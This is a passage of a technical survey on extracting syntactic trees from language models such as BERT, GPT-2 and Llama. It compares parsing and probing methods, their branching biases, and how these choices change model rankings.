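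Suppose the four words with neighbouring distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 also have distances of 0.9 between the first and third and 0.5 between the second and fourth. The older method groups the first three words, but the average distance within that phrase is now (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.47. Adding 0.2 for the pair inside it gives the left-branching tree a total of 0.67, leaving out the average for the whole sentence, which every tree shares. Grouping the words into two pairs gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the lowest total of the five possible trees.

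They also combined the trees from the 20 heads that did best on the validation sentences. *Revisiting the Practical Effectiveness of Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Kim, 2022) later compared several ways of combining heads. None of these set-ups uses the right-branching term.

| Method, without the bias term | BERT-large | GPT2-medium | XLNet-base |
|---|---|---|---|
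| Cut at the largest distance | 34.2 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Lowest-cost tree, best single head | 38.7 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| Lowest-cost trees, all heads in the best layer | 40.6 | 28.2 | 39.7 |
| Lowest-cost trees, 20 best heads | 44.4 | 38.2 | 46.0 |
| Lowest-cost trees, each head kept only if it helps | 45.0 | 38.0 | 47.0 |
| Lowest-cost trees, wider search for a set of heads | 44.5 | 40.8 | 46.7 |

BERT-large beats GPT2-medium in all five newer set-ups, though by only 0.7 points with a single head. It scores up to 45.0 without the right-branching bias, slightly more than it scored under the older method with the bias. BERT's attention weights therefore already contained the information needed for better trees, but the distances between neighbouring words did not capture it. This weakens the idea that BERT lacked that information. However, the five results are not independent, because they share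 the same cost formula and validation sentences.

GPT2-medium scores between 38.0 and 40.8 except when the method combines all the heads in one layer, where it drops to 28.2. The 2020 settings fit this pattern, since a single head worked best for both GPT-2 models and an average worked best for both BERT models. Always averaging heads would favour BERT. XLNet-base loses its lead whether the method uses a single head or a whole layer.

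All these methods still depend on correct trees to choose the heads. Kim tested this dependence by combining sixteen models and reducing the number of validation trees. F1 fell from 55.3 with all 1,700 trees to 49.4 with 17. This 5.9-point loss is larger than GPT2-medium's original lead over BERT-large, although Kim did not test whether fewer trees would change the ranking of individual models. However, the chosen heads also work beyond the treebank used to choose them. Kim, Li and Lee chose heads using English trees and applied them to eight other languages, where performance in most cases fell little or even improved.

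A different approach doesn't require choosing a head, and its only setting is the layer. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, adapted tests that linguists use to decide whether a group of words is a phrase. They replaced the group with a single blank, blanked out everything around it, or moved it to the start or end of the sentence. Each time, they measured how much the representations of the unchanged words shifted. A real phrase should cause smaller shifts than other groups of the same length.

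This method recovers 69% of prepositional phrases from BERT-large, up from 39% under the 2020 method without the bias. GPT2-medium's advantage on these phrases therefore appeared under one method and isn't evidence that BERT fails to represent them. Li and Lu's method works only for models trained to fill in blanks, so it can't give a comparable score for GPT-2.

Li and Lu's results reorder the four models they cover. BERT-base was last of the four under the 2020 method without the bias, but here it comes first with 49.0, ahead of RoBERTa-large (48.8), BERT-large (48.2) and RoBERTa-base (46.7). This order depends on when the results are rescaled to make phrases of different lengths comparable. Li and Lu did this after adding up the results of the three tests. When they rescaled each test's results before adding them, RoBERTa-large fell to 46.3 and went from second place to last.

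### Trees from newer models

Nobody appears to have ranked the large models of 2025 and 2026 by the constituency trees extracted from them, so we don't know whether such a ranking would depend on the method. In July 2026, *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* cited three examples of parsers that draw on pretrained models, the latest from 2024. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) builds trees from the representations of language models, but these trees are modeled on dependency trees.

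The closest work on a chatbot uses only the model's responses. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, showed ChatGPT one sentence with some words deleted and asked it to delete words from another sentence in the same way. The deleted words in the example always formed a phrase, but the instructions didn't mention phrases. They paired each test sentence with many examples and looked for the tree that best accounts for the resulting deletions. In their illustration, the deletions from "John found the cat" are "the cat" 53% of the time, "found the cat" 44% and "John found" 3%. The right-branching tree contains the first two as phrases, so it accounts for 97% of the deletions, compared with 56% for the tree that pairs "John found" with "the cat".

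The trees accounted for about 80% of the real deletions by ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and matched the treebank better than chance. Liu, Xiang and Ding also gave the deletion task to GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3, but built no trees for them. They measured how often these models deleted a whole phrase, and whether the choice matched the type of the phrase deleted in the example or the type of the larger phrase around it.

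The choice of method matters here too. In the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the journal version, one reviewer argued that probabilities should be multiplied, not added up as shares of the deletions. The supplement to that version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), reports four ways of combining them, of which three gave similar results and one did not. It also compares these trees with ones that ChatGPT wrote when asked directly to parse the same sentences. Even for a single model, the two methods largely disagreed about which sentences it parses well, with correlations between their sentence-level F1 scores below 0.422 in every condition.

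## Three extraction methods that order BERT and GPT-2 differently

Kim and colleagues changed one term in one method and saw BERT overtake GPT-2. Li and colleagues compared three methods on models they had trained themselves. Two methods ranked BERT and GPT-2 in opposite orders, and the models tied under the third. Li and colleagues also trained every model again on English with the words of each sentence reversed, to find out how much each method favours right-branching trees.

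One method is the syntactic-distance rule from Kim and colleagues, without its bias term. The other two start from a table that relates every word in the sentence to every other word.

### Scoring spans by attention

Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, studied a network that translates English into German. They noticed that attention was strong within phrases, so they scored each span of words, from word *i* to word *j*, by the attention that stays inside it:

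score(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*[*x*, *y*] / (*j* − *i* + 1).

The sum runs over all pairs of words *x* and *y* in the span, and *w*[*x*, *y*] is the weight that *x* places on *y*. Because each word's weights add up to 1, the score is the average share of the words' attention that stays within the span. The method cuts the sentence where the product of the two parts' scores is highest, then splits each part the same way.

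Suppose the weights for "Dogs chase small cats" are as follows, with one row for each attending word:

| | Dogs | chase | small | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| chase | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cats | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A cut after "Dogs" gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A cut after "chase" gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and one after "small" gives 0.73 × 0.4 = 0.29. The method therefore cuts first after "Dogs" and then after "chase", which produces the correct tree.

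Even when attention contains no information about phrases, this rule tends to produce a particular tree shape, which depends on the model. If every word in BERT spreads its attention evenly over a sentence of *n* words, a span of length *L* scores *L*/*n*. The product is then highest when the two parts are equally long, so the trees are balanced. In GPT-2, no word attends to later ones, so with even attention the three possible cuts in a four-word sentence score 0.64, 0.42 and 0.25 from left to right. The first word therefore splits off first, then the second, producing a right-branching tree.

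Mareček and Rosa demonstrated their method on 42 sentences without scoring the trees. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) scored a later version, which looks for runs of words that all attend to the same word. Its trees reached an F1 of up to 32.8 on English and 43.6 on German, under a lenient count that accepts any phrase that doesn't cross a correct one. Mareček and Rosa attributed most of the difference between the languages to the treebanks, because the English treebank's trees branch strongly to the right, while the German treebank's are flatter and more balanced.

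### Hiding one word, then another

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word matters to BERT's prediction of another. They replaced word *i* with a blank and recorded the representation at that position. Then they blanked out word *j* as well and recorded the representation at position *i* again. The impact of *j* on *i* is the distance between the two:

*f*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*hᵢ*(without *i*) − *hᵢ*(without *i* and *j*)‖.

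Blanking out *i* first forces BERT to predict the missing word from its context, so the distance reflects what *j* contributes. A five-word sentence takes 15 runs of the model, one for each word and one for each pair. In the phrase "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", "transitions" stands next to both "media" and "on", but the impact between "transitions" and "media" is far greater. The correct tree also places "transitions" closer to "media" than to "on".

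To build a constituency tree, Wu and colleagues looked for the cut that makes the average impact high within each part and low between the parts. The word at the cut stays with the right-hand part, as in the right-leaning parser that Dyer and colleagues had criticised. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule so that their scores would be comparable with the published ones, and reported that removing it lowered the score on section 23 by only 0.9 points.

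With the standard BERT-base, their method scored 42.1 on section 23, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. Its trees contained more of the noun phrases than the right-branching trees did (45% against 25%) but fewer of the verb phrases (47% against 72%). Li and Lu, who perturbed whole spans and searched for the best complete tree, later recovered 65% of the noun phrases and 39% of the verb phrases from the same model. BERT's responses to missing words therefore contain information about phrases, at least in the full-sized model.

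GPT-2 is harder to test this way because hiding a later word doesn't change the model's representation of an earlier one, so half of the impact table would be zeros. The difficulty also affects other, newer methods. *Perturbation* (2026) says its technique can't reliably study tasks in left-to-right models when the necessary context comes later in the sentence, as it often does when the task is to work out which sense of a word is meant.

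### The same models under three methods

Li and colleagues trained base-size BERT and GPT-2 models and an LSTM on a million lines of Wikipedia and the training part of the Penn Treebank. They chose the layers and heads on the Treebank's section 22 and tested on section 23.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spans | 27.8 | 27.9 | GPT-2 by 0.1 |
| Syntactic distance | 24.9 | 31.1 | GPT-2 by 6.2 |
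| Perturbed masking | 35.8 | 32.4 | BERT by 3.4 |

These F1 scores pool the phrases from all sentences, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of individual sentences. Pooling gives long sentences more weight. If a parser finds both phrases in a short sentence and 6 of the 18 in a long one, its average F1 is 67 but its pooled F1 is 40. Right-branching trees score 35.8 when pooled, about 4 points lower than when averaged.

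BERT scores 35.82 under perturbed masking, the same as this baseline to two decimal places. BERT may have produced right-branching trees for almost every sentence, though we can't confirm this from the score alone. The baseline reaches that score without a language model, so BERT's lead over GPT-2 is poor evidence that it knows more grammar. GPT-2's trees differ from the fixed shape, and on balance the differences lowered its score.

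The standard BERT beat the baseline by 2.3 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The F1 calculation lowers the baseline too, so it probably doesn't explain why Li and colleagues' BERT had no such margin. Li and colleagues' much smaller training set is a more likely reason. They kept it small because they had to train every model twice, and training on reversed text at full scale would have cost too much.

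### Reversing the language

A method without a branching bias should work equally well on languages that branch to the right and to the left. Comparing English with a left-branching language such as Japanese would test this, but the two languages differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues reversed the word order of English instead, which turns every correct tree into its mirror image. They defined the branching gap as

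*B* = F1 on English − F1 on reversed English,

where each score comes from a model trained on text in that order. A positive gap indicates a bias towards right-branching trees, and a negative gap indicates the opposite.

| Method | BERT, reversed | GPT-2, reversed | BERT's gap | GPT-2's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spans | 29.6 | 23.5 | −1.8 | +4.4 |
| Syntactic distance | 25.2 | 36.3 | −0.3 | −5.2 |
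| Perturbed masking | 19.5 | 22.0 | +16.3 | +10.4 |

Reversing the words changes the ranking under two of the methods. Under perturbed masking, BERT goes from leading GPT-2 to trailing it by 2.5 points. Under attention spans, BERT goes from a tie to a 6.1-point lead, because GPT-2 does worse on the reversed language. The even-attention example predicts this drop, since GPT-2 would still tend to produce right-branching trees in a left-branching language.

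Averaging the scores for the two word orders roughly cancels out a branching bias. BERT then leads GPT-2 by 0.5 points under perturbed masking and by 3.0 under attention spans, but trails it by 8.6 under syntactic distance. Branching bias can explain most of BERT's original lead under perturbed masking, but not all of the disagreement between the methods.

### Testing the parser and the features separately

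The gap shows that a method favours one direction, but this bias could come from the parser, the features it receives, or the language model. Li and colleagues tested the parsers first. They gave each one random scores between −1 and 1, so that neither a model nor its features could affect the trees. To test the features, they filled the representations or the attention weights with random numbers and passed the resulting distances to the syntactic-distance parser, which had shown almost no bias. They repeated both tests with ten random seeds and extended them to Chinese and German treebanks.

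| Tested with random numbers | English gap | Chinese gap | German gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-span parser | −0.08 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Syntactic-distance parser | +0.03 | −0.48 | +0.07 |
| Perturbed-masking parser | +10.70 | +10.39 | −8.12 |
| Representations | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| Attention over all words | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Attention over earlier words only | +7.27 | +4.12 | −3.90 |
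| Fixed right-branching trees, for comparison | +25.42 | +11.66 | −8.55 |

Without any information from a model, the perturbed-masking parser scores 26.1 on English and 15.4 on reversed English. Random trees score about 18.3 on both. The parser's 10.7-point gap between English and reversed English is more than three times the 3.2 points that Li and colleagues measured for the parser from the LSTM models, even though both parsers keep the word at the cut on the right. If both parsers were equally likely to cut at any word, they would produce any given tree equally often. The additional bias must therefore come from which words the perturbed-masking parser tends to choose.

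Wu and colleagues lost only 0.9 points by removing the bias. Their BERT had learned from 3.3 billion tokens, so its impact tables probably gave the parser more useful information than random numbers do. Li and colleagues did not run the unbiased version on their own models. Doing so would have shown how much of BERT's 35.8 depended on the parser.

The German results help show that the bias comes from the method rather than from something peculiar to English. Fixed right-branching trees do worse on the German treebank than on its reverse, and the gaps for the perturbed-masking parser and for attention over earlier words also become negative. With random scores, the perturbed-masking parser does better than random trees on English, but on German it reaches only 9.0, while random trees reach 17.0.

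In the calculation above, the distances shrank along the sentence for a GPT-2 head that spreads its attention evenly. The bias in attention over earlier words matches that result, and Li and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

A branching gap near zero rules out a preference for one direction, but not for other tree shapes. With random scores, the attention-span parser reaches 21.4 on English, about 3 points more than random trees, and it also beats them on Chinese and German. Li and colleagues suspect it favours balanced trees, and the even-attention calculation for BERT supports this. The branching gap can't detect this bias because reversing a balanced tree gives another balanced tree.

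### BERT, GPT-2 and the LSTM without the known biases

Li and colleagues then combined two parts that had passed these tests, the syntactic-distance parser and the representations, and excluded attention.

| Model | English | Reversed English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| LSTM | 28.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| Random trees | 18.3 | 18.4 | 18.3 |

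BERT leads GPT-2 by 1.1 points on English and trails by 0.9 on reversed English. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-2 models trained on the same English text with different random seeds could differ by about 1.5 points. BERT's lead is smaller than that, so another training run might have reversed it, and the two models are tied on this evidence.

The comparison also explains GPT-2's 6.2-point lead under syntactic distance. In the earlier experiment, the search could choose either representations or attention. BERT's scores are identical when only representations are available, so its best setting had evidently used them already. GPT-2's score falls from 31.1 to 23.9 without attention. The original comparison had therefore set BERT's representations against GPT-2's attention weights, and GPT-2's lead disappears when both models have to use representations.

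The ordinary LSTM beats both Transformers, and its 3.8-point lead over BERT on English is much larger than GPT-2's variation across seeds. This doesn't mean LSTMs learn more grammar in general, because the training set was tiny by the standards of BERT and GPT-2. On English, all three models also score well below fixed right-branching trees, which score 35.8. Removing the bias makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting method recovers only a modest amount of structure from any of the models.

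Wu and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on BERT's ability to parse without training on trees. But if the parser is biased toward the right tree shape for the language, part of the score comes from the parser, so the score may not be a lower bound.

More recent work suggests that variation between seeds can be much larger than 1.5 points. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) took three networks that build trees as they process text and trained each one three times on the same 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random seeds. For one network, GPST, the similarity to left-branching trees was 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8 in the three runs. For another, StructFormer, the agreement with dependency trees from an automatic parser ranged from 14.4 to 25.5. These networks have a component designed to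 produce trees, so the spread may be smaller in BERT or GPT-2. Still, Li and colleagues' gaps of −2.2 for GPT-2 and +2.5 for the LSTM in the final experiment could easily be partly noise, as they acknowledge.

### Whether models learn reversed English equally well

The branching gap also assumes that a model can learn reversed English as well as English. If it can't, a lower score on the reversed language might reflect a worse model rather than a biased method. The probability of a sentence is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities of its words from the front or from the back. In theory, a left-to-right model should therefore do equally well in both directions, but in experiments it doesn't always.

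*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that GPT-2 models trained on backward scientific text predicted it worse than forward models predicted the original, at all three sizes tested. But *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained from scratch reached similar losses in both directions, including in German, Korean and Arabic. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), reversed Italian was easier to predict than real Italian.

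Part of the inconsistency may come from how researchers reverse the text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that reversing the letters and then retraining the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, produces different pieces. The forward and backward models then learn from different sequences, so the theoretical equality no longer applies. Li and colleagues reversed only the order of the words, so this should affect their results less.

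A difference in learning is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. BERT's score falls by 16.3 points under perturbed masking but rises by 0.3 under syntactic distance, so the model trained on reversed English can't simply be much worse. But reversed English is artificial, and real left-branching languages have other features, such as case endings, that might help a model find phrases. The Chinese and German tests don't address this limitation because they used random numbers instead of trained models.

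### GPT-2's unexplained gap

The tests of separate stages don't explain GPT-2's gap of −5.2 under syntactic distance. The parser has no measurable bias, and random attention over earlier words gives a positive gap of +7.3. GPT-2's representations give a negative gap, but only −2.2, and the higher scores came from attention. If GPT-2 had just learned reversed English less well, its gap would have been more positive.

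One possible explanation is the search for a head. GPT-2's 36.3 on reversed English is only slightly above 35.8, the score fixed left-branching trees would get there, since they mirror right-branching trees on English. The search may have found a head whose distances tend to grow towards the end of the sentence, which would produce mostly left-branching trees regardless of the words. It may equally have found a head that tracks phrases better in reversed English than any head does in the original. Counting how many of the extracted trees are fully left-branching would help distinguish these possibilities, but Li and colleagues report only the F1 scores.

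## Two dependency probes with the same parameters and opposite results

The three methods that Li and colleagues compared use different information from a model and build trees in different ways, so they can disagree for many reasons. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compares two probes that differ only in their loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Each probe consists of one matrix applied to the same representations, and both turn distances into a dependency tree by the same rule. Even so, one probe did better on UUAS in most languages, and the other did better on DSpr in all of them.

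### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning called their method the structural probe. It trains a matrix *B* so that the squared distance between two words, *d_B*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖², is close to the number of links between them. For a sentence of *n* words, the loss is

(1/*n*²) · Σ |*d_T*(*i*, *j*) − *d_B*(*i*, *j*)²|,

where *d_T* is the number of links between two words in the correct tree and the sum runs over all pairs of words. A sentence of *n* words has *n*² pairs, so dividing by *n*² keeps long sentences from dominating the training.

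Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not settle why. The reason may be geometric. If every link in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words *k* links apart are √*k* apart in space, so their squared distance is exactly *k*. Plain distances can't fit every tree. If three words all depend on a fourth, each should be at distance 1 from the fourth and 2 from the other two, but the fourth word would then have to be the midpoint of all three pairs, which is impossible.

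The probe tests the demanding hypothesis that the representations encode the tree distance between every pair of words, not just which words are linked. It can't build good trees from word identity alone. On ELMo's first layer, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, the probe reached a UUAS of 26.8, far below the 48.9 obtained by linking each word to the next.

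### Training the same matrix to get the tree right

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the distance formula but took their loss from an established parsing method, the structured perceptron. For each sentence, training finds the minimum spanning tree under the current distances and compares its total length with that of the correct tree:

loss = (total length of the correct tree) − (total length of the minimum spanning tree).

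No tree is shorter than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the correct tree is the shortest. The distance between two unlinked words affects the loss only if it is small enough to put a wrong link into the minimum spanning tree.

"Dogs chase small cats" shows what this loss leaves out. The correct tree links "Dogs" to "chase", "chase" to "cats", and "cats" to "small", so the four words form a chain. Suppose a probe outputs only two values, 1 for "near" and 2 for "far":

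| Pair | Links apart | Near/far output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, chase | 1 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1 |
| cats, small | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs, cats | 2 | 2 |
| chase, small | 2 | 2 |
| Dogs, small | 3 | 2 |

The minimum spanning tree contains all three correct links, so UUAS is 100% and the perceptron loss is zero. The structural probe's loss is above zero because the predicted distance for the last pair is wrong.

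DSpr is also imperfect. It compares ranks, and tied values share an average rank. The true distances have ranks 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 6, and the near/far outputs have ranks 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, so their correlation is √0.9, or about 0.95.

### When a better tree has a worse DSpr

A probe that outputs only "near" and "far" gets a lower DSpr on longer chains. In a chain of 20 words, the true distances run from 1 to 19, and DSpr falls to about 0.52 even though every link is still correct.

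Another probe predicts every distance as if the two middle words of the chain had swapped places. It gets 17 of the 19 links right, and 36 of the 190 distances are wrong by 1.

| Output for a 20-word chain | UUAS | DSpr | Total error in the distances | Perceptron loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near/far | 100% | 0.52 | 969 | 0 |
| Two middle words swapped | 89% | 0.99 | 36 | 2 |

The near/far output does better on UUAS and the perceptron loss, while the other output does much better on DSpr and the structural probe's loss. A long chain is an extreme case, though. If one word is linked directly to the 19 others, the true distances are all 1 or 2, so the near/far output has a perfect DSpr.

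Each DSpr figure here is a single correlation over all pairs. Hewitt and Manning computed a correlation for each word, averaged the results over sentences of the same length, and then averaged over lengths from 5 to 50, so every length counts equally. They also ignored punctuation when computing UUAS.

### Nine languages in multilingual BERT

Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran both probes on multilingual BERT, a 12-layer version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used sentences with known dependency trees in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, and tuned each probe separately for each language.

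The perceptron parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. The parser's DSpr was especially low in Japanese and Arabic, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues speculated that this was because the treebanks for these languages have longer sentences. The 20-word chain fits that explanation, since the DSpr of near/far distances falls more as sentences get longer.

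To test whether the parser's trees were good even though its raw distances scored worse, they built the minimum spanning tree from each probe's output and computed DSpr from the number of links between each pair of words in that tree. In the 20-word example, this would raise the near/far output's score from 0.52 to 1.00. Across the nine languages, the mean difference between the probes shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. Most of the structural probe's advantage had therefore come from the parser's raw distances rather than from worse trees.

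Oddly, the parser's clear lead on UUAS did not reappear in these recomputed scores. One wrong link can change the distance between every word on one side of it and every word on the other, so a few badly placed errors can lower DSpr as much as many minor ones.

All these results come from the last layer of one model. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues found in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) that the structural probe worked best on layers 7 and 8 of multilingual BERT. The 11.1-point gap in English might be different at those layers.

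### Which of the two metrics to prefer

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommended UUAS. Researchers have long used it to evaluate parsers and understand it well, and it distinguished the two probes, while the recomputed DSpr did not. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also argued that anyone who proposes a new metric should justify it separately from the study of any particular model.

Hewitt and Manning had given some reasons for using distances. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away. A model that encoded these distances could use them to match the verb with the right noun. Distances also make the result depend less on arbitrary choices about which word heads a phrase. Hewitt and Manning conceded that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but they were not trying to parse as well as possible.

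One reviewer of the 2020 comparison objected that the perceptron loss builds the tree constraint into the training, so it is unclear whether the probe would have found trees without it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Hewitt and Manning's narrower claim. A probe that only separates near words from far ones fails to show that the geometry of the representations matches the whole tree, however good the trees it produces.

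### Nonsense words and the score of GPT-2

A disagreement between two probes on one model doesn't show that they would rank models differently. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) came closer to testing this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, where they ran both probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They mainly wanted to know whether the probes rely on word meanings. In "The chef ate the soup", for example, a probe could link "ate" to "soup" because people eat soup.

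They trained the probes on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails, reviews and similar text. They then tested the probes on 1,398 other sentences, in their original form and with many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by made-up words of the same grammatical form. "The chefs eat the soup" might become "The plosks dreff the snarm". The correct tree stays the same, so a probe that used only grammar should do equally well on both versions.

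Two of the baselines ignore the words, so they score the same on both versions. "Path" links each word to the next. "Majority" uses the links most common in training sentences of the same length. A third baseline, Fast+Pos, runs the probe on fastText vectors combined with information about each word's position.

All three models did worse on nonsense sentences under both probes. Under the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, but every model still beat every baseline, and BERT led Fast+Pos by 20.4 points. Under the structural probe, BERT's lead over Majority on DSpr fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below Path's 0.584.

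The two probes therefore seem to give opposite results on whether GPT-2 encodes useful structure beyond word order. However, the gap of 0.004 is tiny, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe only on DSpr and the perceptron probe only on UUAS. Scoring each probe on both metrics would show whether the probe or the metric caused the difference.

The choice of sentences also affects the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. Because Majority's score is fixed, their leads over it imply that BERT was ahead of RoBERTa by 0.004 on ordinary sentences and by 0.020 on nonsense. Someone who saw only the results for ordinary sentences would probably call the two models tied.

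The treatment of split words may have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. When a model split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's representation, whereas the 2020 comparison averaged the pieces. In BERT and RoBERTa, that first representation can include information from the rest of the word, but in GPT-2 it can't, because attention doesn't reach later pieces. Models probably split made-up words more often than familiar ones, so GPT-2's vectors would often lack information about endings such as "-ing" that help identify a verb. The perceptron probe used the same vectors, so this problem can't fully explain why the two probes disagreed about GPT-2.

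Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about how much syntax the three models encode. The lower scores might reflect weak probes, since they had never seen nonsense words in training. A fair test would require training them on such sentences too, but there weren't enough made-up words to do that. They concluded only that existing probes rely partly on meaning, and that nobody should cite the scores as evidence about syntax alone.

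They also pointed out that the task leaves out the direction and label of each link. Without these, five words have only 125 possible trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels in the treebank's annotation scheme raises the number to more than a billion.

### Two schemes for drawing the correct tree

Both probes learn from trees that people drew under a particular set of rules, and linguists disagree about the rules. Kulmizev and colleagues compared two schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other and attaches function words, such as prepositions, to them. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a more central place. The schemes differ by one link in "She moved to Canada":

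| Scheme | Links |
|---|---|
| UD | She–moved, moved–Canada, to–Canada |
| SUD | She–moved, moved–to, to–Canada |

A chain that joins each word to the next matches all three SUD links but only two of the UD links. Changing the annotation scheme can therefore change the baseline's score as well as the models' scores.

Kulmizev and colleagues tested multilingual BERT and separate ELMo models for 13 languages. They added Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which learns a matrix *B* so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖*Bhᵢ*‖², approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. They allowed links only from a shallower word to a deeper one, which gives each link a direction. They measured the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words attached to the correct head.

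BERT scored higher than ELMo under both schemes. It scored above 79 in some languages, while ELMo's best score was 65, in Hindi. However, the ELMo models were smaller and were trained on much less text.

Averaged across languages, both models fitted UD better than SUD. For BERT, the difference was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points with a weighted average of all layers. The difference varied widely between languages. UD scored more than 10 points higher in Italian and Japanese, SUD tended to fit better in Basque, and neither was clearly better in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

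Tree height explains much of this pattern. A tree's height is the number of links from its top to its deepest word, and it averages 4.2 in UD and 5.9 in SUD. The difference is much larger in Japanese (4.4 and 8.2) than in Korean (3.9 and 4.1). Across the languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD correlated with UD's lead in probe accuracy at 0.82. Full parsers built on BERT scored almost the same with UD (89.9) as with SUD (89.6), so SUD is not simply harder to learn.

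The structural probe's loss may be part of the reason, because the probe has to fit every distance in a tree, and taller trees contain longer distances. The perceptron probe has to predict only the links, so it might show a weaker preference for UD, but Kulmizev and colleagues did not run that probe.

Here the choice of scheme mostly raised or lowered both models' scores, and the gap between the models was too large for that choice to reverse their order. It could more easily reverse the order of two closely matched models, particularly in a language such as Japanese, where the scheme makes a difference of more than 10 points.

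### A probe that also reads direction and type

A probe based on distance alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the same words are linked in both. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) extends the structural probe to capture the difference. In the resulting polar probe, the length of the vector *B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*) indicates whether two words are linked, and its direction indicates the type of link.

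Training adds a second term to the structural probe's loss. For pairs of links from the training trees, it compares the cosine of the angle between their vectors with a target. The target is 1 (the same direction) if the links have the same type, such as verb and subject, and 0 (right angles) if they don't. The term is the average squared difference between the cosine and its target, and it has ten times the weight of the distance term.

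The probe labels a new link with the type whose average vector lies closest to the same line as the link's vector. Whether the two vectors point the same way or opposite ways determines which word is the head.

On Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS, and its labelled attachment score (LAS), which requires the link, direction and type all to be correct, was almost twice as high. Training a probe on distances alone seems to obscure the link types. Diego-Simón and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, to measure how well the angle between two links shows whether they have the same type. The polar probe reached 0.95, while the structural probe reached 0.74, lower than the 0.80 for the raw representations with no probe.

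The polar probe ranks the models in an unexpected order:

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018) | 340 million | 16 of 24 | 70.2 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 7 billion | 16 of 32 | 62.9 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 7 billion | 16 of 32 | 60.6 |

BERT-large leads by more than 7 points with about a twentieth of the parameters. Diego-Simón and colleagues took this as a sign that the probe works best on models trained to fill in blanks. They also reported that the polar code becomes more precise in the latest models, which is hard to reconcile with BERT-large, a 2018 model, ranking first.

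The direction of attention may explain the ranking. In "small cats", Llama computes the vector for "small" before it reaches "cats", so that vector can't reflect the link between them. BERT can adjust both vectors. Because the probe measures the difference between the two, BERT has more ways to produce the right distance and angle. If this is the reason, the ranking reflects where each model stores information about a link, and Llama may have the same information in a form that the probe can't read. BERT may instead encode more grammar, and LAS alone can't distinguish the two possibilities. Whether models with higher scores also write more grammatically is a separate question.

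### Which links the probes miss in larger models

A single average also doesn't show which links a probe gets wrong. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) applied the structural and polar probes to layer 16 of the same three models and scored them link by link. They used the English Web Treebank and 80,000 generated sentences with controlled structure.

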